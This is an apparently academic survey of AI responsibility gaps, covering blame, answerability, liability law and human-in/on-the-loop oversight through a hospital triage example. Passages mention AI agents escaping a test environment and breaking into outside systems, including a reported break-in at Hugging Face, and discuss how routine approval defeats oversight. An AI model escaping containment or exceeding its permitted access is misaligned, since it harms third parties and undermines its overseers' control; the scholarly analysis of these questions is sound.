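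A hospital can foresee that its AI tool will make some mistakes without foreseeing a particular one. In *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, Alexandra Frye uses Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what we know we do not know) and opaque ignorance (what we cannot yet imagine). Developers know that models perform worse when conditions differ from their training data, and that automation changes how users behave. They may not know when either problem will cause harm, but they know enough to test for both. Frye therefore rejects the excuse that a model learned something nobody programmed. When a harm was unforeseeable, she thinks we should judge the company less harshly but still expect it to put things right.

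General warnings about AI are weak evidence of fault because they apply to every system. Everyone at the hospital knew that AI makes mistakes. If that were enough to make this death foreseeable in the sense that matters for blame, careful hospitals would be as open to blame as careless ones. A warning supports blame only if it gave somebody reason to take a precaution and they failed to take it. For example, IT staff who know that models do badly on patients unlike those in their training data should check whether the hospital's patients differ from those patients. If they checked and found no difference, the warning gives no further reason to blame them.

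Suppose a developer tests AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, and the agents escape the test environment and break into another company's computers. On the ordinary understanding of negligence, the developer could be at fault even if nobody who worked there had imagined an attack on this particular company. It would be enough that a careful developer would have expected agents like these to attack outside systems and would have taken precautions that this one did not.

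The developer could reply that it had no reason to expect such an attack, or that its precautions were reasonable at the time. But after seeing its agents attack an outside system, it will find it much harder to argue that a second attack of the same kind was unforeseeable.

### Supervising the machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, objects to the idea that machines act on their own. He begins with two crashes from 2016. One of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google said it clearly bore "some responsibility". A Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car, and Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". The companies disagreed about who is responsible for an automated car, but both held that someone was.

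Nyholm agrees that an automated car is an agent of a kind, since it pursues goals and follows traffic rules. But people set those goals and can take over from the car or update its software. He compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but Nyholm considers this something the two do together, with the parent in charge. To show who is responsible in such collaborations, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult is ready to step in, so we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks the same is true of people who supervise cars or military robots, and that the difficult question is which of them is most responsible. He suggests asking, among other things, who can stop the machine, who is best placed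 to observe it and who understands how it works.

Köhler accepts that people supervise these machines but denies that the two collaborate. On Michael Bratman's account, two agents do something together only if each intends that *they* do it. A passenger may intend to use the car to get home, but the car's only goal is to reach the address, and it can do that without intending anything about the two of them. This objection does little to weaken Nyholm's conclusion, because Köhler also holds the humans responsible, as users of an instrument.

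The bank robbery is also a bad model because the adult is to blame for planning a crime, whereas the nurse and the IT staff planned to treat patients. Supervising a tool that makes a mistake is not wrong in itself, so we still need to know whether they supervised it badly. Nyholm himself cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who think accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect drivers to stay alert enough to prevent them.

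de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, points to cases in which several people are involved but do not obviously share a project. The bank robbers have one plan and one leader. A car's owner wants to get to the shops, and the company that updates its software wants to sell cars. Nyholm calls such cases very difficult and does not try to settle them. He also accepts that there could be genuine gaps if people lost control of a machine altogether, so his reply works only where the supervision is real.

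### Switching it on

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that a person can keep control without supervising anything. He imagines a fully automated car factory where a worker presses a button at the start of each cycle and the robots build a car without stopping. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio allows that it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible if this causes harm. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they were carrying out a program that adapts to circumstances, and they did so only once somebody pressed the button. He's comparing this with an alarm clock, which a person can choose to ignore by staying in bed, while the program has no such choice about its start button.

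He then applies this to Sparrow's commander. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, so the control condition holds. The commander could also have foreseen that an autonomous weapon might make errors, and so can be to blame when it kills the wrong person.

This shows that the commander had some control, but by the same reasoning, almost anyone who starts something that ends in harm would be to blame. A driver who has had her car checked regularly could still have stayed at home, and she knows that cars sometimes crash. If a wheel comes off, she passes both of Calderonio's tests, yet she is not to blame. The accident would not have happened if she had not set out, but that only makes her one of its causes. The receptionist who typed in the patient's symptoms correctly was a cause too. To distinguish the driver from the reckless commander, we have to ask whether it was reasonable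 to start, which is Köhler's question again.

It can also be hard to say who pressed the button. At the hospital, the board approved the tool, the IT staff installed it and the nurse logged in at the start of a shift. A timer or another program can also start software. Calderonio sees a related difficulty in harms that appear months or years after somebody starts a system. He is inclined to hold that person responsible, but admits that this does not fit easily with the usual ideas of intent, fault and causation. His paper is inconsistent about how much the argument achieves. He first says that it may narrow the responsibility gap without entirely closing it, which is much easier to defend than his later claim that it closes the traditional gap because whoever presses the button assumes full responsibility.

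### Fault further back

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he could have decided not to drive while he was still sober. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this case to show that people can be indirectly to blame for harm. Similarly, if you sabotage somebody's car, you may well be to blame when they crash it, and engineers may be to blame for an accident involving a self-driving car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people often believe in a responsibility gap because they have not looked far enough back at the decisions that led to the harm. They also argue that companies could not escape blame by using machines, because anyone who deliberately sets up a machine to do wrong on their behalf is to blame for setting it up.

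Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the harm was an accident if nobody was at fault at any earlier stage. Their example is a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes.

They go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. On their definition, a gap exists when blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible, so there must be someone who can be blamed, which contradicts the definition. The argument may work against their own definition, but it doesn't apply to Matthias's, which requires only that nobody had enough control to be responsible and so involves no contradiction.

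They consider control gaps the real danger and give a machine's makers and regulators a duty to prevent them. Makers and regulators can breach this duty before any harm occurs. They can fulfil it by adding safety barriers or restricting where the machine operates, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas. The hospital could send every patient with chest pain to a doctor, whatever the tool's ranking. This would be worth doing even if Matthias were right about blame.

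But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also assume that a control gap always results from a failure by the people who made the machine possible. If the triage tool has a dangerous flaw that reasonable testing did not reveal, it has less control than it should, yet nobody has been careless, so Matthias's problem returns. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a blameless accident always falls within the range of acceptable risk. That seems wrong here, because the hospital would switch the tool off as soon as it discovered the flaw.

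### Many small faults

The problem of many hands needs a different reply, because in these cases several people are at fault, but each only slightly. Suppose that a clerk mislabelled a few of the training records, an engineer put off a minor check until the next update, and a manager ended the trial a week early. The nurse, near the end of a long shift, glanced at the patient rather than examining him. The patient would have lived if any one of them had done a little better. Each deserves mild criticism, but a death seems to warrant more serious blame, and four minor faults do not make any one person seriously blameworthy.

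Königs sets this problem aside because it is not specific to autonomous systems. The overview *Responsibility gaps* notes that many of the best-known cases involve large disasters caused by people. Still, AI can make the problem worse by adding people who have never met to the chain. The clerk may have worked for a contractor in another country, years before the hospital bought the tool.

Sometimes a larger fault lies further back. If somebody at the hospital had the job of preventing small lapses from combining to kill a patient, and neglected it, that person's fault was not small. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe organizations in which bad management pressures staff into mistakes. The pressure excuses the staff, and the managers are to blame. Frye observes that the company deploying an AI system usually decides its goals, its safeguards and how it will be monitored, so the number of people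 involved is a poor excuse for that company.

But several people may have shared the job of preventing small lapses from combining, and each may have fallen slightly short. David Copp argues that when no member of an organization is to blame for its wrongdoing, we should conclude that the organization itself is a moral agent and blame it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that an intuition that someone must be to blame cannot give an organization the ability to respond to moral reasons. If the hospital lacks that ability, some people still deserve a little blame, but nobody deserves blame in proportion to the death. Most definitions of a responsibility gap do not cover this kind of shortfall.

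### When everyone was careful

The hardest case for the critics is one in which no one is even slightly at fault. Suppose ten patients a year used to die while waiting at the hospital, and only four a year have died since it adopted the tool. The board knew that the tool would sometimes rank a seriously ill patient too low. The IT staff tested it thoroughly and found nothing to suggest that it would fail on this patient, who had clear signs of a stroke. Any competent nurse would have recognized them, but the nurse on duty was treating the patient the tool had ranked first.

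On Calderonio's stronger claim, whoever switched on the tool is fully responsible for the death. This is hard to accept, since switching it on was the right decision and saves about six lives a year. Nyholm would have us look to the people who supervise and update the tool. They should correct the error, but he gives no reason to think they deserve blame for it. Köhler would call the death an accident. So would Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, if the risk was acceptable. Matthias would say that nobody had enough control over the ranking to be responsible for it.

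Köhler and Matthias therefore agree about what happened and about whether anyone deserves blame. If a responsibility gap is simply a harm caused through an AI system for which nobody can justly be held responsible, then calling the death an accident just gives the gap another name. Calling it an accident denies the gap only if the definition also requires that somebody ought to be responsible. Königs notes that his own view also depends on the definition. He would say that gaps do not exist if the definition requires that it be appropriate to hold someone responsible. Under the definition he prefers, he says that they may exist but need not worry us. Himmelreich and Köhler treat the dispute as partly a problem of conceptual engineering, which means deciding what concept we should use.

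There is still disagreement about whether something has been lost. Before the hospital had the tool, a nurse who overlooked clear signs of a stroke would probably have been to blame. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a person who did the same thing would have been. The stroke case seems to qualify, whereas a death from a rare condition that any careful nurse would have missed does not. Königs replies that the comparison is unclear, because a human who made the mistake might also have had an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should compare the machine with a young child, whom we would not blame either. But if a child had ranked the patients, we would ask who gave her the job. The hospital's answer is that the tool does the job better overall than people did. That justifies using it, but it also means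 that nobody is at fault for some deaths that would once have been a person's fault.

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a technology-based gap and criticizes both optimists who want to bridge it and pessimists who want to ban the machines. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that there are gaps but denies that they are unique to AI, because she questions whether blaming people is valuable or legitimate in general. Her view makes the stroke case less unusual, though few people would want to question whether a nurse who had spent the hour on the phone should be blamed.

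Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do no harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can avoid blame will take less care. Königs answers that only careful people escape blame through a gap, so it is still just to blame or punish careless people and make them pay compensation. This is right in principle, but careless people can claim to have been careful. If investigators cannot tell the difference, the threat of blame gives people less reason to take care.

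Sparrow objected that killing people without anyone being responsible shows them no respect. Königs thinks that we can show respect in other ways, such as with a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, even if that requires autonomous weapons. By the same reasoning, the hospital respects its patients by using the tool that saves the most lives. That is a good reason to keep the tool, but the stroke patient's family may still feel that somebody at the hospital owes them something.

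## Answering for harm without being at fault

Someone at the hospital may owe the stroke patient's family something even though nobody there did anything wrong. Under one proposal, someone would have agreed to take the blame before the hospital started using the tool. Under another, the people involved owe the family an account of what they did, whether or not they are to blame. A court can also order someone to pay compensation without finding anyone at fault.

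### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing, such as a military commander, could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this a "blank check". The commander may have no other causal connection to the weapon's acts. In exchange for the prestige of the office, the commander agrees to take the blame if, for example, the weapon bombs soldiers who are surrendering.

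*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the idea to all autonomous robots. Champagne and Tonkens think the arrangement is just because the person volunteers before anyone knows how things will turn out. Someone a crowd picks to blame after the harm is a scapegoat, while someone who steps forward only afterwards is a martyr, like a Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. Blaming the robot itself would be a pretence. In 1386, people in Falaise dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a man's clothes and hanged it, and Champagne and Tonkens think punishing a robot would do as little for justice.

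They also expect blank checks to prevent harm. A person who will take the blame for a robot has a strong reason to insist on more testing, and if nobody is confident enough to vouch for the robot, it won't be used.

Suppose the chair of the hospital's board had signed a blank check the day before the launch, and the tool then ranked the stroke patient too low and the patient died. Champagne and Tonkens quote the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's objection that nobody can fittingly blame a faultless person, whatever that person has declared. A chair who approved the tool carelessly deserves blame with or without a signature, but signing does not make it fitting to blame a chair who was careful, just as nobody comes to deserve hatred by volunteering for it.

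Criminal law punishes some offences without proof of fault, but these are mostly minor regulatory ones that carry little stigma. It would be much harder to justify convicting a careful commander of a massacre. Giving the commander more freedom to refuse would make the arrangement fairer, but then perhaps nobody would accept responsibility, and the responsibility gap would return. Champagne and Tonkens can answer that the robot would then stay switched off, but at the hospital that would mean more patients dying while waiting. They acknowledge the danger of too much caution and suggest that less autonomous machines might provide most of the benefits.

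Champagne and Tonkens answer the main objection by arguing that indirect fault is enough if the person has agreed to bear it. Whoever activates an autonomous robot, they say, makes its later acts possible and knows that it might do harm, even if nobody can say what harm. But like Calderonio's argument about the start button, this does not distinguish a careful chair from a reckless one, who would be to blame even without having signed anything. Champagne and Tonkens also intend their proposal only for machines whose decisions no human guides, so it may not cover a triage tool whose goal the hospital set.

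It is also unclear whether powerful people would accept such terms. *A Moral Bind?* doubts that a related proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard is feasible, given the likely incentives inside armed forces.

### Taking on a duty to explain

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes a different way of taking responsibility, which he and David Enoch have both defended. They think a person can become responsible for something simply by declaring that they take responsibility for it. This would be a *normative power*, a power to change people's duties through a speech act. Patients use such a power when they consent to an operation, which permits the surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. In Kiener's version, the person takes on answerability rather than blame. They then have a duty to explain what happened, and perhaps also to apologize and help prevent it from happening again.

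The case for this power is based on a comparison with promises. If a colleague promises to cover your shift, you can hold them to it or let them off, and this control is valuable in itself. People who have been harmed have a similar interest in someone owing them an explanation. A hospital spokesman who talks to the family as a courtesy can stop when the questions become awkward, but a board member who has taken on a duty to explain has to keep answering.

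Champagne and Tonkens object to taking responsibility after the harm because they think a just community should turn martyrs away. But as they note, Kiener limits this power to people who were involved in developing or using the system, which rules out their example of a celebrity. Letting an engineer who worked on the tool explain it to the family also doesn't seem unjust, because nobody is punishing the engineer. Their other worry, that there may be no volunteers, is more serious. The hospital could address this by making the duty to explain a condition of certain jobs, which is easier to justify than requiring people in those jobs to accept liability to blame.

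*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies the idea to medicine. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He therefore does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues want the people involved to take on responsibility for such errors even though they are not, strictly speaking, to blame. The clinicians and the hospital would explain the decision and answer for the harm, while the developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from recurring.

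They reason that all these people chose to make or use a tool knowing that nobody could fully explain its mistakes. They conclude that refusing to take on a share would be wrong, though not blameworthy. They call this *forced supererogation*, where a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong but blameless. The idea is hard to accept because, if refusing is wrong, taking on a share looks like an ordinary duty, and it is not clear what volunteering adds.

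Lang and colleagues also accept that people can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault" when they do not believe it. The nurse who was treating somebody else while the stroke patient waited would mislead the family by saying that. It would be better for the nurse to tell them what happened, including that there was no sign of a problem with the ranking.

Another objection to the normative power, which Kiener considers the strongest, is that saying "I am responsible" cannot create responsibility where there was none. He can now answer that people like the nurse were already responsible in one sense before they said anything.

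### Why a blameless person owes an account

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. His solution relies on the idea that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. The driver meets both conditions, because all drivers have a duty to avoid running people over. The word "strict" comes from law, where strict liability does not depend on the person's state of mind.

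Kiener bases his argument on John Gardner's view that if we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, parents who had good reason to take their children to the beach but could not go should take them the next day, or at least apologize. The lorry driver did everything his duty required, but the harm his precautions were meant to prevent still happened.

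Kiener works out the next best thing for the driver by first asking what the driver must not do. It would be callous for the driver to call the child's death bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. The family can demand that he acknowledge his part, describe what happened and what precautions he took, and assure them that he respects other people's rights. His answer can be short and need not include a technical explanation, so the nurse can likewise answer to the stroke patient's family without knowing why the tool ranked the patient as it did.

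Kiener thinks the driver would owe the family an answer even after they learned whether he had been careful, because they may still want to hear it from him and are entitled to. If Kiener is right, answering is more than a way of investigating fault. He presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but admits that this argument is not conclusive. A critic could reply that ordinary decency explains our expectation just as well.

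David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's judgment. He denies that the driver is answerable, because a driver who did nothing wrong has no reason to change how he makes decisions. Baum and colleagues discuss his further objection that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against their conduct. They had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

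They adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver may have had no chance to avoid this child, but he had an earlier chance to check his brakes and keep to a safe speed. The reasons for these precautions are also the reasons against running people over, so he was already responding to those reasons when he took the precautions. Similarly, the hospital's IT staff had no sign that the tool would fail on the stroke patient, but they had time before the launch to test whether it missed emergencies.

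This reply depends on people being able to foresee the type of harm. A missed emergency, for example, is an obvious danger of a triage tool. But if a machine caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, nobody would have had a real chance to guard against it, and Shoemaker's objection would be much stronger. Champagne and Tonkens accept that autonomous robots might cause new kinds of harm, but think whoever vouched for the robot should answer for those too.

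### Too many people to question

Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a duty to guard against the harms normally associated with it. For a self-driving car, he includes engineers, testers, compliance officers, users, interface designers, safety consultants and executives. When the car crashes, many of them are also among the causes. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. By this standard, even the receptionist who typed in the stroke patient's symptoms may owe the family a brief account.

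In one of his examples, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

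Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their causal contribution, because each is responsible only for the part they caused. Kiener replies that this confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole of it. If two assassins shoot a man and it takes both bullets to kill him, neither has caused a separate part of his death. Kiener accepts that a smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but he thinks each contributor still has to answer for the whole harm. He follows Michael Zimmerman, who points out that a person can be fully responsible for a harm even when others are responsible too.

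People use "shared responsibility" to describe different arrangements. Kiener means that each person answers for the whole harm. Lang and colleagues divide the tasks between clinicians and developers. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, mean that each party is proportionally responsible. If responsibility is divided, the IT staff can answer for the testing and send the stroke patient's family elsewhere with every other question, and perhaps nobody will answer for the death as a whole. Under Kiener's arrangement, nobody who shares responsibility can send the family elsewhere, although each person may know only part of what happened.

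But the family cannot question everyone, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that it may be appropriate to approach those who are more responsible first. This gives little guidance at the hospital, because it is hard to say whose actions mattered most. The patient might have lived if the board had rejected the tool, if the IT staff had trained it differently or if the nurse had looked along the queue.

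His normative power is more useful here. Someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to question them first, so the choice of where to start is no longer arbitrary. Baum and colleagues, who want people to oversee AI agents through rules set in advance, also treat the order of questioning as a problem that good governance can solve. For example, before the launch, the hospital could name a board member to meet the family after any death and bring in the nurse and the IT staff to answer the questions only they can answer.

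### Paying without finding fault

Under strict answerability, a person who explains that they took care has usually met their obligation. Strict liability is harsher, because the defendant has to pay however careful they were. But it also gives the family money, for example to replace the patient's income, which an explanation cannot do.

Custers and colleagues describe three grounds on which the law can make somebody pay for harm. The most familiar is fault. The second is that somebody could have prevented the harm, which helps explain why parents can be liable for their children and manufacturers for unsafe products. The third is benefit, on the principle that those who gain from a risky activity should bear some of its costs. Custers and colleagues expect benefit to become more important as machines become more autonomous, because the people who make and use them may be unable to prevent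 some of the harm.

Claims for negligence and vicarious liability would both fail against a hospital where everyone took care. The family's best chance might be product liability. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer therefore has to compensate people injured by a defective program, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

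A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account whether it can keep learning after its release. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

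Suppose the hospital bought its tool from a company after the new rules took effect. The stroke patient's family could argue that patients are entitled to expect a triage tool to recognize clear signs of a stroke, as any competent nurse would. The company could reply that patients are safer with the tool than they were without it. The family of the patient with the rare condition would have a weaker claim, because a careful nurse would have missed that condition too. A court might well find no defect, and the family would then get nothing. Custers and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with a drone that lands automatically to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft. The drone may do damage while working as intended.

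Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could presume everyone involved to be liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. It could also recognize partial liability, for example when someone had a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. Taken literally, the presumption would make the careful nurse liable along with the company, because nurses owe their patients a duty of care. Custers and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach might discourage innovation.

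*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal for AI agents by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, which draws on medieval English animal law. They would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare low-risk systems that have an owner to Pomeranians. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The owner would have to correct such mistakes and compensate anyone harmed by them.

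More dangerous systems with an owner are "pit bulls" and need closer regulation. One example is AI that prioritizes emergency room patients, for which hospitals and manufacturers can be liable. "Foxes" are hard to control but mostly tolerable, such as a freely available language model that thousands of developers have copied and modified. A dangerous system that nobody controls is a "wolf".

Köhler compared AI with police dogs to show how the owners of AI can be careless. The comparison can also support liability without carelessness, since Custers and colleagues note that dog owners are commonly liable for their dogs even when they are not at fault. If lawmakers applied the same rule to triage tools, the hospital would have to compensate both families.

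The rule would be useless against a wolf, because a wolf has no owner to pay. But it may not always be obvious which systems are wolves. Farrar's example of a wolf is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Those agents surprised their makers, but they had a well-known owner, so they look more like pit bulls.

### Whether anything is still missing

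Suppose the stroke patient's family receives everything these proposals can justly provide. A board member meets them, the nurse and the IT staff answer their questions, and the company's insurer pays. There is still nobody to blame, so on the simplest definition of a responsibility gap, the gap has not narrowed.

Kiener replies that a lack of responsibility is a gap only if responsibility is needed. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and nobody thinks that anything is missing. He argues that once there is a fair and workable system for making people answer for the harm AI does, it is unclear why we would also need blame. Such a system would show victims respect and encourage people to take care. Blame may still be justified in some cases, such as when the answers reveal that the IT staff skipped their tests.

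This is persuasive when everyone took care, because only blame is missing, and nobody deserves it. It is less convincing as a general claim about what blame is for. A careless team might not mind having to explain itself if it knew nothing worse would follow, so answerability probably encourages care partly because it can lead to blame.

Champagne and Tonkens doubt that compensation could be enough, and think that relying on it alone would bypass justice. Their objection is fair when a reckless board pays the family and carries on as before. It is harder to say what injustice remains when a careful hospital has explained itself and compensated the family. The family may still want somebody punished, but that does not mean anyone deserves to be.

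## Humans in, on and out of the loop

Explanations and compensation come after a death, but before the hospital switches on its triage tool, it can also decide who has to understand the tool, approve its actions, monitor it and be able to stop it. This arrangement is the tool's *control architecture*, and people usually describe it by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

The hospital could set up triage in three ways. With the nurse in the loop, the tool proposes a patient's rank in the queue, which takes effect only once the nurse approves it. With the nurse on the loop, the rank appears on the nurse's screen and takes effect after two minutes unless the nurse changes it. With the nurse out of the loop, the rank takes effect at once and nobody reviews it.

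The difference is clearest when an emergency calls the nurse away. In the first version, new patients have no place in the queue. In the second, the tool's ranks stand. In the third, the nurse's absence does not affect the ranking.

### Where the terms come from

The loop is a cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts and senses the result. Long before modern AI, engineers asked how much of this cycle to leave to people. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person's control over a remotely operated underwater vehicle varies with the degree of automation.

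In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with turning operators into supervisors. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) explains that designers automate the easy tasks and leave the operator to do the hard ones and watch for rare failures. The operator also gets less practice at taking over as the machine becomes more reliable.

Military planners used the same terms for weapons. The U.S. *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009 predicted that drones would eventually react within millionths of a second, so people would increasingly be on the loop, monitoring certain decisions as the aircraft carried them out. The plan left it to political and military leaders to settle "where responsibility for mistakes lies".

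Writers on autonomous weapons still cite the definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with humans out of the loop needs no human input. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. It quotes Peter W. Singer, who observed that the operator of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has half a second to override it.

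AI agents combine several of these older uses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is supposed to prevent accidents, as in aviation, and authorize important actions, as with weapons. The user's responses may also help train the model, which is what "human in the loop" often means in machine learning. For now, most organizations seem to want a person to approve actions before the system takes them. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to see humans move onto the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

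People still use the terms inconsistently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including people whom others would put on the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" can also reassure people more than it should. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), American defence officials often tell audiences that their policy guarantees a human in the loop when AI makes targeting decisions, although it never has.

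### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two positions by what a person can cause. Their definitions concern a human H and a decision process P:

- H is *in the loop* if and only if no possible run of P can effectively generate a decision without H's contribution.
- H is *on the loop* if and only if every default run of P effectively generates a decision, but there is a possible run in which H intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides what the decision would otherwise have been, or intervenes in P itself.

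A "run" here is one way the process can unfold, which Baum and Laux call a "causal chain manifestation". In a default run, nobody outside the process intervenes. "Effectively" means that the decision has to take effect, so a rank that still needs approval does not count. Under both definitions, H also holds the position *because* the condition is true.

Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. The nurse who must approve each rank is a gate, since nothing happens without that approval. The nurse with two minutes to object is a switch, since they can change a result that would otherwise stand. Baum and Laux think the nurse's causal role differs in kind between the two arrangements, although a well-known scale of automation puts them only one level apart, at 5 and 6.

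Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, draw the line differently, by whether a person can affect what the system produces other than by stopping it. A driver who can only accept or ignore a suggested route is doing "trivial monitoring", which they class as on the loop. Choosing between several routes is an "endpoint action", and planning the trip through a series of questions and answers is an "involved interaction". Under this scheme, a nurse who can only approve or reject a rank is on the loop, even though no rank takes effect without the nurse's approval.

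Baum and Laux's distinction is more useful at first for an inquiry into a death, because it shows what would have happened if the nurse had done nothing. But it leaves out how much the nurse could change, which Chiodo and colleagues draw attention to. A nurse who can reject a low rank but cannot move the patient to the front has much less control than one who can do both.

Baum and Laux's first definition also needs care when two nurses are on duty and either can approve a rank. The process can produce a decision without one nurse if the other approves, so strictly speaking neither is in the loop. It makes more sense to say that the job of approving is in the loop, and then to ask who did that job for this patient.

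They do not define being out of the loop. *In the loop, out of sync* applies the term to systems that people effectively give up control over after deployment. Few systems would meet this description if anyone who can intervene in the process is on the loop. In the third version of triage, the nurse is out of the loop, but the IT staff are on it if they can change the tool's settings or switch it off. It is therefore clearer to say who is out of the loop and for which decision.

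### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways a person can be on the loop, based on when the person intervenes. *Synchronous* supervision takes place during operation, as with the nurse who has two minutes to override a rank. It can take any length of time, as long as the correction can come before the decision takes effect. A doctor who can correct a list of next week's appointments before the letters go out is also supervising synchronously.

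*Asynchronous* supervision means reviewing the system's output later. A ward manager might read the previous week's rankings every Monday, notice that the tool keeps missing strokes and ask the IT staff to retrain it. This can protect future patients, but it comes too late for a patient who has already died from a missed stroke.

*Anticipatory* supervision means setting limits beforehand, such as a rule that sends everyone with chest pain to a doctor. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design by requiring that the limits apply to a live system in a particular setting, and that people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Under the Air Force plan, commanders would similarly decide how much autonomy a drone has on each type of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. Baum and Laux think this kind of supervision may still work for AI agents that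 act too quickly for anyone to follow.

They also claim that only synchronous supervision can make a person causally necessary for a particular result, because the other two kinds act on the process as a whole. This is right about the ward manager, who could not have changed Friday's ranking on Monday, but it seems wrong about limits set beforehand. If the rule about chest pain sends a man to a doctor who saves his life, he might well have died if nobody had written the rule. If the hospital considered a similar rule for strokes and carelessly rejected it, that may be why the stroke patient waited.

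### Some difficult cases

Suppose the nurse has to approve every rank but, after months of seeing few mistakes, now clicks "approve" without reading. The nurse is still in the loop, because no rank takes effect without the click. But Baum and Laux do not regard this as *human oversight*, which they say requires a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, with the aim of substantially reducing the risks from AI. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and also concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

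European data protection law restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", wording that seems to require only a human in the loop. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared human on the loop may protect people better than one who approves everything.

They go further and hold that oversight is always on the loop. A nurse who reads each rank carefully before approving it therefore has two roles, as part of the process and as its overseer. Splitting a single act this way is slightly artificial, but the two roles do conflict, because a nurse who has to keep the queue moving has a reason to approve ranks that an overseer should question.

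A nurse on the loop who checks a patient's rank, correctly judges it sound and leaves it alone makes no causal difference to that patient's place in the queue. Neither does a nurse who spends the two minutes on the phone instead. Baum and Laux reply that watching is still valuable, since the attentive nurse would have corrected a bad rank. But the definition of being on the loop applies equally to both nurses. To tell them apart, we have to know what each was doing and what each would have noticed.

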